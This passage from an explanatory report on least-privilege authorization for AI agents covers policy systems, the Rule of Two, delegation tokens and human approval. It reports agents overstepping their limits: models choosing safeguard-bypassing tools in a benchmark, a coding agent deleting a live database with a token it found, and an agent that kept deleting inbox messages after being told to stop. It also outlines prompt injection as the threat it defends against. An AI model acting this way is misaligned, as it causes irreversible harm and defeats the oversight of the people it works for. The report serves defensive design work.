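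Planning before reading works well for "pay the September invoice" but badly for "do what Alice's email asks", because the planner can't know the steps until someone has read the email. Shi and colleagues use a task like the second as their main example. Progent can handle it by expanding the rules after the agent reads the email, but someone has to decide whether to approve the expansion. A company with mostly repetitive work would do better with CaMeL's approach.

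### MiniScope: calculating the permissions

Both designs leave open the question of which permissions the agent should hold. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) aim to answer it without relying on security experts to write policies by hand or on a language model whose output carries no guarantee.

MiniScope finds the permissions that would authorize each tool call in the agent's proposed plan. Some permissions include others, as full access to a mailbox includes permission to read it. MiniScope arranges the permissions in a hierarchy, gives each a weight, and calculates the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. If the procurement agent plans to search for an invoice and open it, read-only mail access is enough, and MiniScope wouldn't request permission to send. The user then approves the set, much as phone users approve an app's access to the camera. An intermediary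 holds the reusable credentials, so the agent never receives them.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic tasks modelled on ten popular applications. It added 1–6% to the running time and granted less unnecessary access than a method that had a language model choose the permissions. The tests measured unnecessary access and added running time, so their results can't be compared with the attack rates for Progent or the share of tasks completed with CaMeL.

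There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that two permissions can each be sufficient, and as narrow as the service allows, without either including the other. Suppose a tool for fetching attachments accepts either permission to read all mail or permission to read all shared files. MiniScope would use its costs to pick one. But if the company keeps salary letters in its mail and only old brochures in its shared files, permission to read the files is safer, and the permission hierarchy doesn't show that. Somebody who knows the company has to decide which data most needs protecting.

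### The Rule of Two and least agency

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, is a simpler test that a team can apply without building any of this software. It says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

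Meta's rule is aimed at prompt injection, where an attacker needs a way to reach the agent, something worth stealing or altering, and a way to send out the data or make the change. An agent whose task provides all three should not run unsupervised. Meta suggests human approval or another reliable check.

A procurement agent has all three properties almost by definition, since it reads suppliers' invoices, sees the company's finances and makes payments. The company could split the work so that one session reads the invoice and another pays it. But Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa warn that a new session gives no protection if it reads the same untrusted material. The first session would have to pass on something much more restricted than the invoice, such as an invoice number and an amount, and the second would take the bank details from the supplier register. Otherwise, a person has to approve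 the payment.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, goes further with what it calls "least agency". Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025, advises organisations to avoid giving an agent autonomy, as well as access, that its task doesn't need. If the stationery supplier charges the same amount every month, the company can pay by standing order without using an agent. For irregular invoices, the company might let an agent match them with orders but not let it look for another way to pay when a match fails.

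Least agency is harder to enforce than least privilege, because a bank can refuse a payment but cannot control how much initiative the agent takes in requesting it. Least agency is mainly useful earlier, when someone is deciding whether a job requires an agent.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent's choice of tool matters even when every available tool is permitted. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three had ordinary privileges, and three had wider access or bypassed a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent had to record that an employee had a new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and skip the checks.

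The ordinary tools returned a temporary error on the first attempt, and the agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%.

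Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a stronger tool. It chose one first in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. In one experiment, it made a model much less likely to carry out harmful tasks, yet the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the request to update a personnel record is harmless, and the problem is how the agent carries it out.

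Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest that agents choose badly partly because nothing tells them how much privilege each option uses. They propose "elastic least privilege". An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more for a limited time, within an envelope set by its owner and below a ceiling of combinations that it may never hold. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

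*s* × (the sum of *h* × *w* over everything borrowed).

Here *w* is the power of each permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already accumulated. With the Rule of Two as the limit, *s* is 1.5 for a session with one of the three properties and 3 for a session with two. The system always refuses a request that would add the third.

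In one worked example, a coding agent needs to repair a public project. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes at the outset would use 240 units of its budget. If it borrows read access first, adds write access only after finding the fault, and returns both as soon as it finishes, it uses 93. In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish what it has read.

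These numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested the whole system. The ceiling prevents the leak regardless of prices. The price is meant to influence agents' choices, which works only if they respond to it.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran Yang and colleagues' scenarios on eight models. They tried adding a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", instructing the models to use the least privilege necessary, and doing both. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, gained most from the combination.

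| What the model received | Used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column of percentages uses the original study's measure, by which privilege labels halved over-privileged choices. The second column shows that the labels mostly delayed those choices, because the model usually turned to a stronger tool after each ordinary one had failed once. Any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt. Labels giving response times didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the information about privilege did have some effect of its own.

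The second column also suggests that the original figure of 30% understates how often models choose more powerful tools than they need. But the tests made every ordinary tool fail at first, which would be unusual in a working company. Without those failures, the two smaller Qwen models used a stronger tool in only 6–8% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose one even with the failures. It completed only 19.9% of tasks because it typically tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the problem, though an organisation might well prefer that behaviour for payments.

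Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement with little overhead but can't replace it. If an agent can do its task through the normal personnel system, the surest way to stop it from writing directly to the database is to withhold the tool for doing so.

### Two incidents

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat product for talking to potential buyers on their websites. The tokens connected Drift to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Google's threat intelligence team said that over 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. The attackers did not need to deceive the chat agent, because whoever holds such a token can do whatever its scope allows. *Beyond OAuth* notes that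 the service can't distinguish one permitted use of a token from another.

A website chat tool needs to look up a contact and record a sales enquiry. If its token had allowed only that, the thieves would still have obtained some names and email addresses, but not the support correspondence in which customers had left passwords. Restricting the internet addresses that could use the token would have prevented even more. Okta, a company that sells login systems, reported that attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. A shorter token lifetime would have helped less if the thieves could keep obtaining new tokens from the same source.

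The second incident involved no attacker. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens of that kind could also delete volumes. The deleted volume also held the backups. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

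The deletion would have failed if the token had been able to manage only web addresses, or had been restricted to the test environment. Giving the agent fewer tools might have made no difference, since it could run commands and had found the credential by itself. The limit had to be in the token, and only Railway could offer a token that narrow. A forgotten token in a file also lets an agent bypass the system that issues access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa say that their own guarantees depend on every route to a resource passing through that system, and call this their most demanding assumption.

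PocketOS also shows the limits of the Rule of Two. By Crane's account, no hostile text was involved. The agent had only two of the three properties, access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, so the rule would have let it work unsupervised.

### Lost usefulness

Tight limits block some legitimate work. In the *aiAuthZ* trial, a strict list of approved payees reduced completion of ordinary banking tasks from 100% to 80% on both models because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The list prevented no successful attacks in that test, since the undefended models had already resisted every attack.

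*SkillScope* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and found that 6,590 of them did more than the user's task required. Restricting those skills cut the number of unnecessary actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed their legitimate tasks. Limits seem to interfere less with legitimate work when they block actions the task never needed than when they block actions that are merely unusual.

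A first payment to a new supplier is the difficult case, because it is a normal part of business and also what a fraudster would ask for. It makes sense to have a person approve those payments and let the agent handle payments to familiar suppliers. The organisation has to keep approval requests rare, since people who receive too many start to accept them automatically.

### Policies written by another fallible model

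Progent relies on a language model to write its rules, and that model can itself be unreliable. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the attack rate stayed below 5% with every policy-writing model they tried. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, which a person without a list of trusted tools would also have struggled to tell apart. When people who knew which tools to trust wrote the rules, the attack rate fell to zero.

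The two models also have different jobs. The agent has to interpret everything it reads, while the policy-writing model can start from the user's request, before any hostile text has arrived. The policy-writing model becomes vulnerable when it updates the rules. The solver helps then, provided that the approver sometimes rejects an update. A procurement department that pays invoices every week can rely on models even less, because somebody can write "pay only registered accounts" once and make it a fixed rule that no model may override. Progent supports such rules. A general assistant that books flights in the morning and edits spreadsheets in the afternoon has a much greater need for new rules for each task.

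### Agents that use a mouse

Progent doesn't cover agents that work by mouse, since clicks don't show what an agent is doing. Shi and colleagues suggest restricting such an agent to certain areas of the screen, but one button can confirm payments of any size.

It is more promising to place the limit elsewhere. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes ceLLMate, which intercepts the requests a browser sends to websites, and VeriSafe Agent, which checks the expected result of an on-screen action against formal rules. Both need someone to build and maintain an accurate model of what the application does. For a bank's website, it is easier to give the agent its own login, with permission to view accounts and prepare payments but not to release them. The bank then enforces the limit wherever the agent clicks.

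### Harm within the permissions granted

Limiting an agent's access to what its task needs can't prevent harm that it does with that access. An agent that pays suppliers might pay a genuine one twice, or pay for paper that never arrived. Progent doesn't address attacks that only change what an agent writes, such as a false report telling the finance director that a supplier is reliable. Several agents' permissions can also combine to allow something that no single agent could do, as *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) discusses.

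Time limits don't solve this either, because a disclosure can take seconds. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge this limitation of their budget, which restricts how much access an agent holds and for how long. They recommend either prohibiting access whose misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use.

If the procurement agent can pay only registered suppliers, and only up to the amount ordered, an attacker can no longer send the money to a new account. But a dishonest supplier with a genuine order can still invoice for goods it never delivered, and every rule in the table of five levels would allow the payment. Someone has to check the warehouse to catch this, or the company needs good evidence that the agent will check.

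## Delegation from people to agents and between agents

The procurement agent could hand the warehouse check to another agent, perhaps one that the warehouse team already runs. It would have to give that agent at least enough access to look up the order. This is delegation, which means passing some of one's authority to another party, who may pass part of it on. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from merely splitting up work because delegation also assigns responsibility for the result.

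### Delegation, shared passwords and impersonation

A manager who wants the stationery bill paid could give an AI agent her password. The agent could then do everything she can, and the logs would record its actions under her name. She would have to change the password to stop the agent.

Impersonation keeps the password secret but has much the same result. The manager logs in, the service issues a token, and the agent presents that token as if it were the manager, so nobody can later tell from the token which of them made a payment. *AI Identity* (2026) traces this practice to two assumptions in the OAuth standard: that a person is there to consent, and that access passes only once, from one program to one service. Developers who use OAuth for agents without changing it either replay the user's token or issue broad keys that stay valid.

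With delegation, the agent has its own identity and presents a credential that identifies the agent and the manager and lists what she has allowed. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires that agents not impersonate users and act only under a delegation from one.

A service can also benefit from knowing that it is dealing with an agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it the whole patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had described the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

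### The confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can still use its permissions for the wrong person, which makes it a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that folder. The billing records were in the same folder. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

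Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He doesn't blame the compiler's code, which was correct when written and became unsafe only when someone added the folder permission. Blocking the billing file by name would have left the other sensitive files in the folder exposed.

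The procurement agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the finance department has authorised it to pay any registered supplier up to £10,000, and staff across the company send it requests. A marketing assistant who isn't allowed to approve payments asks it to settle a £4,000 invoice from a friend's design firm. The agent requests the payment with the finance department's credential. The payment system confirms that the agent may pay £4,000, and the money goes out without the assistant needing hidden text or a stolen password.

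Tymshare first let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the change didn't extend easily to permissions for things other than files. Hardy preferred what computer scientists call a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and permits its use. (This is different from the sense of "what a system can do".) Instead of typing a file name, the customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file would have no such capability to pass for it.

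Under this design, the assistant's request would have to include her own credential, which doesn't authorize payments, so the agent couldn't make the payment. This works only if the agent uses the right credential. If it holds several and the model picks one, a persuasive email could lead the model to pick the finance department's. It is safer for software outside the model to attach the credential of whoever made the request.

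### Passing on less than one holds

A person or agent delegating authority should be able to pass on just part of it, which security engineers call attenuation. Tomašev and colleagues want agents that delegate a task to pass on only the access it requires, so that an attacker who takes over the last agent in a chain gains very little. Limits can apply to scope (this invoice, up to £312), time (until three o'clock), conditions (only from the company's network) or depth (the recipient may not delegate further).

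*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, would make part of this compulsory. Delegators could never pass on permissions they lack, and systems would have to validate every step of the delegation chain. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the chain's length. Its rule on scope is looser than the one Tomašev and colleagues propose, because an agent could still pass on all its permissions.

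Attenuation limits the amount each credential authorises but not the total across credentials. An agent with a £500 limit could give ten other agents £500 each, and no single grant would exceed the first agent's limit. The payment system therefore has to count all ten agents' payments against the original £500.

Tomašev and colleagues also want separate control over the right to delegate, since an agent may use a permission well but judge poorly which other agents to trust with it. Such an agent might need an outside verifier to approve the transfer.

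### One payment through two agents

South and colleagues call their proposal authenticated delegation. It should let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using. They propose three tokens:

- an ID token for the person, issued by an identity provider (a service that confirms logins for other services);
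- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its limitations;
- a delegation token, which the person signs. It refers to both ID tokens, can list what the agent may do, and gives an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the person has withdrawn it.

Suppose the manager delegates the stationery bill to the procurement agent, which delegates the payment to a payment agent. The two delegation tokens might contain the following.

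| | Manager to procurement agent | Procurement agent to payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The manager | The procurement agent, for the manager |
| Scope | Read stationery orders and invoices; pay the supplier | Pay the September invoice only |
| Maximum | £500 | £312 |
| Recipient | The account in the supplier register | The same account |
| Expires | Friday, 5 pm | Today, 3 pm |
| Condition | The invoice matches an order | The invoice matches an order, and the warehouse has confirmed delivery |
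| Further delegation | One step | None |

When the payment agent asks to pay £312, the payment system makes these checks:

1. The signatures are valid, and the identity provider recognises the manager and both agents.
2. The agent making the request is the one to which the procurement agent delegated the payment.
3. The procurement agent had permission to delegate, and passed on no more than it held.
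4. The manager herself may approve a £312 payment to this supplier.
5. Neither token has expired, and nobody has withdrawn either of them.
6. The amount, account and conditions match, and nobody has already used this permission to pay the invoice.

If all six checks pass, the bank moves the money and the log records the manager and both agents. The fourth check would have stopped the marketing assistant.

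The example combines the three tokens with OIDC-A's rules for chains, and few companies could set it up with standard products. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that a service can verify cryptographically.

Ibrahim and Li doubt that tokens should hold this information, because a token's contents stay fixed once a service has issued it, and a chain needs several nested tokens. They would store delegations as links in a database and evaluate the chain at every request. If the manager left the company, deleting her link would stop both agents. They provide formal proofs and measure the added running time on large synthetic models, but they don't report a trial in a working company.

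Agents also tend to pass work on in ordinary language, which is much less precise than a token. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent reply with its own structured interpretation of the limits. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it takes this to mean read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, the total amount and the vendor's name. Either the user or the project-management agent then approves the interpretation. If the agent approves it, no person has checked whether the meaning changed between agents. South and colleagues warn that even people who review such rules may miss subtle errors.

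Their scheme has other drawbacks. People may have to authorise an agent separately at each service, and the identity provider could track the agent's activity across all of them.

### Within one company and between companies

Tomašev and colleagues consider a more ambitious setting, where agents hire other agents they have never dealt with. The delegator can't rely on knowing the recipient, so it needs to be able to check the work. Their method, "contract-first decomposition", has an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise split it into smaller tasks. For example, "Find out whether this supplier is reliable" would be hard to verify, so the agent might split off a task that is easy to verify, such as "Find the signed delivery note for this order".

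Each agent would verify the work of the agent it hired and pass signed evidence back up the chain. If monitoring software flagged suspicious behaviour, it would cancel the active tokens along the whole chain. The paper proposes a framework meant to inform future protocols, so it can't show how well such markets would work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun with the easier case of agents inside one organisation. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) outlined a project at the institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle actions "on behalf of" someone, and how to trace an agent's action to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. They planned to build on existing standards,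 including OAuth. They excluded external agents from untrusted sources, at least initially, so the project would not cover a supplier's agent that negotiates with the procurement agent.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session for 10 November on what NIST had learned from them. Three publications followed the comment period:

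- On 27 August, Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, opened a series of posts with the argument that agents need a strong identity foundation.
- On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. They don't concern agents alone, but stolen tokens were what exposed the companies that used Drift.
- On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series with design principles for agent identity.

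Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's October principles. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST says no single control solves the confused deputy problem, and recommends combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and fixed access decisions.

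NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a potential project with a draft description to come. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) Companies can follow the principles, but they don't yet have a tested example to copy.

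### Harmless permissions that combine

A company can limit each agent's credentials and still not know what its agents can do together. Suppose a procurement agent can prepare payments and file delivery notes in the warehouse records, but can't release money. An approval agent can't prepare payments, but it releases any prepared payment that has a delivery note. Although neither agent can pay anyone alone, together they can pay for goods that never arrived, because the approval agent relies on a note that the procurement agent wrote.

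*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, a July 2026 preprint by Christophe Parisel, proposes a way to look for such combinations before deployment. The company draws a tree of its systems, with the whole organisation at the top and individual files and queues at the bottom. The distance between two actions on different resources depends on how high up their branches meet:

distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

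*D* is the number of levels below the top at which the branches meet. *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' factors. This example uses *F* = 1.35, which Parisel assigns to a resource that controls access to something else and for which either confidentiality or integrity matters. If the company's tree divides into departments at the top, two pairs of actions compare as follows.

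- Confirming deliveries in the warehouse department and releasing payments in finance: the branches meet at the top, so *D* = 0 and the distance is 1.35 × 1/2 = 0.675.
- Registering suppliers and releasing payments, in two teams within finance: *D* = 1 and the distance is 1.35 × 1/8, or about 0.169.

The company then sets a maximum distance between any two actions within one agent's reach. With a limit of 0.5, the figure in Parisel's own example, an agent could hold both finance permissions but could not combine warehouse confirmations with payments.

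An agent's reach includes the actions of other agents it can influence. Parisel counts one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the distance between their actions passes a second threshold. Messages count as influence in both directions because even a reply can contain an injected instruction. This idea of reach is close to Miller and Shapiro's definition of authority, which includes what a program can cause through others.

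The method also flags pairs in which one agent can influence the agent whose approval it needs, as the procurement agent does by filing the delivery note. In Parisel's example of ten invented agents, the method flags two pairs for approval problems, although all four agents stay within their individual limits.

Distance is a poor guide to fraud, though. Registering a fake supplier and then paying it is a classic way to steal from an employer. Both steps may take place within finance, at a distance of 0.169. Reading the canteen menu in facilities and releasing payments in finance would score higher, at 0.675. Parisel's example uses a threshold of about 0.219 for influence between agents, so the method would not count the influence of an agent that registers suppliers on an agent that pays them if both worked only in finance. If a single agent held both permissions, the method would raise a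 separate warning, but only if somebody had recorded that registering a supplier makes it possible to pay it.

Parisel acknowledges that the distance measures how widely actions are spread across an organisation, not how severe they are, so the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. The sensitivity labels don't cover financial loss. The paper is a single-author preprint with an illustrative example, and nobody has yet shown that the method finds dangerous combinations in a real company. Its most useful part may be the search for agents that can influence their own approvers, which a company could carry out without calculating the distances.

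### Who answers for an act that nobody chose

Suppose the warehouse agent mistakes a delivery to another office for the September stationery and confirms that the stationery has arrived. The procurement agent accepts the confirmation, and the payment agent pays £312 for stationery that never came. Every credential was valid and the manager wanted the bill paid, but no one chose to pay for missing goods.

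Tomašev and colleagues explain how such errors spread using the term "zone of indifference", which in the study of organisations means the range of instructions that people follow without thinking critically about them. Current AI models generally comply unless a request clearly breaks a rule, so a misunderstanding may pass through a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it. They recommend building agents that stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

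It also proposes that each company be liable to the one that hired its agent. If company A's agent hires B's, and B's hires C's, A can claim its loss from B even if C caused it, and B can then claim from C. This works only if B and C can pay, so agents would put down a deposit before starting work. If one company runs all three agents, it bears the loss because it has nobody else to claim from.

The law of agency already covers some of these cases for human representatives. South and colleagues explain that, under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for a representative's act if a reasonable outsider would think the representative had authority to perform it, even if the principal never granted that authority. A supplier that could verify an agent's credential would need to rely less on appearances. South and colleagues also discuss a dispute in which Air Canada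 argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost, although no employee had chosen the chatbot's words.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding each agent's actions cryptographically to a responsible person, and its identity to its model and usual behaviour. It addresses open financial markets, where somebody could launch a swarm of cloned agents, commit fraud and deny owning them. A signed delegation would make the denial much harder, and a service could refuse any agent without an owner. In such a market, identity could prevent some harm as well as record it.

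An identity system would not have prevented the £312 mistake, because the company already knew whose agents were involved and each agent stayed within its limits. The system would record which agents took part. If the log also included the messages between them, the company could trace the error to the warehouse agent and correct it, but only after the money had gone.

A name on a credential also doesn't show who could have prevented the mistake. The manager agreed to a payment of up to £500 and never saw the delivery report. Whoever decided that one agent's report should be enough to release another agent's payment seems more responsible, but that person's name is on neither delegation token. A company that wants its records to show who is answerable should also record who approved the workflow.

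## Human approval of an agent's actions

The manager in the stationery example never saw the delivery report, so she couldn't question it before the company paid £312 for missing goods. She would have had the chance under an approval requirement, which is a rule that a named kind of action waits until a person accepts it. A person can also watch an agent and interrupt it, review its work afterwards, or shut it down.

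| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The action itself, if the reviewer sees what is wrong with it | A harmful action that looks ordinary |
| Supervision with power to interrupt | The steps that remain | Steps the agent has already taken, or takes faster than anyone can follow |
| Review afterwards | Repetition of a mistake, and lasting loss if someone can undo it | The first harm |
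| Shutdown | Anything further by that agent | Earlier actions, such as a payment already with the bank |

Whether a person should review an agent's action before or after it happens depends mostly on whether the organisation can undo it. If the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder, somebody can move it next week, so review afterwards is enough. If it emails one supplier's prices to another, a later review cannot undo the disclosure, so a person has to review the message before the agent sends it.

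Reversibility also depends on time. If a payment waits in a queue until five o'clock, the company can cancel it before then, but probably can't recover it the next morning. A delay can therefore make an irreversible action reversible, as it did for deletions on Railway after the PocketOS incident, provided that someone checks the action during the delay.

Interruption and shutdown need a mechanism that doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Revoking its access to the mailbox would have worked better than sending another message. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends routinely building in all of these controls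 except shutdown, and warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

### How people answer approval requests

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

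A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of requests. Anthropic's better evidence of carelessness is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, but only 3% of requests for individual actions. This comparison is also imperfect, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design.

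Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had switched on automatic approval. Some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. People who receive too many requests stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue.

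Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the periods from when Claude starts working to when it stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

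That may be true, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason shows that users would notice a dangerous command. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

### What reviewers miss

Approval fatigue worsens automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Refusing an agent's action also takes more effort than approving it, because approval takes one click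 and a reviewer who refuses must find out what to do instead.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made a visible check fail, but when code passed the checks despite a hidden defect, they often missed it while feeling sure of their judgement. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. A forged invoice that matches a real purchase order is the same kind of hidden defect.

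Three experiments have measured how often people refuse an agent's request when they should.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Requests they should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain approval prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code prompts | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |

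The experiment in the first row comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In the third row's experiment, the research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester accepted it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

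People missed a much larger share of bad requests in Anthropic's experiment, where each session had only one, but the experiments differed in too many other ways for rarity alone to explain the gap. Some of Yan's bad requests were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the reviewers in that experiment allowed. Anthropic's testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, and may have cared less than they would about their own computers. Still, bad requests in a working company should be far rarer than 1 in 2 or 7 in 18, so the two higher figures may be optimistic.

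Automation bias varies in strength. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in only 9.0% of cases, and the West Point sample in only 3.9%. Both groups were far more prone to the opposite fault, unwillingness to accept an algorithm's advice, at about 45%. The participants had a judgement to make, which is different from clicking through the day's fiftieth request while trying to finish another job.

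### The cost of checking everything

Suppose the procurement agent proposes 400 actions a day for 250 working days, and 1 in 1,000 would do harm. That is 100,000 proposals a year, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful ones stops 60 and lets 40 through. If each proposal takes 15 seconds to review, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on them.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 400 actions are irreversible, and the company requires approval only for those. Review falls to 5 minutes a day. If irreversible actions are as likely to be harmful as the others, 5 of the year's 100 harmful proposals are irreversible, and the reviewer misses 2 of them, just as she would if she checked every action.

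The approvals that take up the other 95 minutes a day would take about 396 hours a year and catch 57 harmful actions that the company could have undone, or roughly 7 hours for each mistake caught. Requiring approval for every reversible action is worthwhile only if the average mistake would take more than 7 hours of work to find and repair. This comparison assumes that somebody finds the mistake, so if the company drops these approvals, it has to spend some of the time it saves reviewing the records.

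The assumptions about the reviewer are optimistic. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, 86 of the 100 would go through. Fifteen seconds is also short for careful review. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants using a plain prompt took a median of 16 seconds and let 55% of bad requests through. With the best display, they took 33 seconds and let 24% through. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 400 requests would take 3 hours and 40 minutes a day, while reviewing 20 would take 11 minutes.

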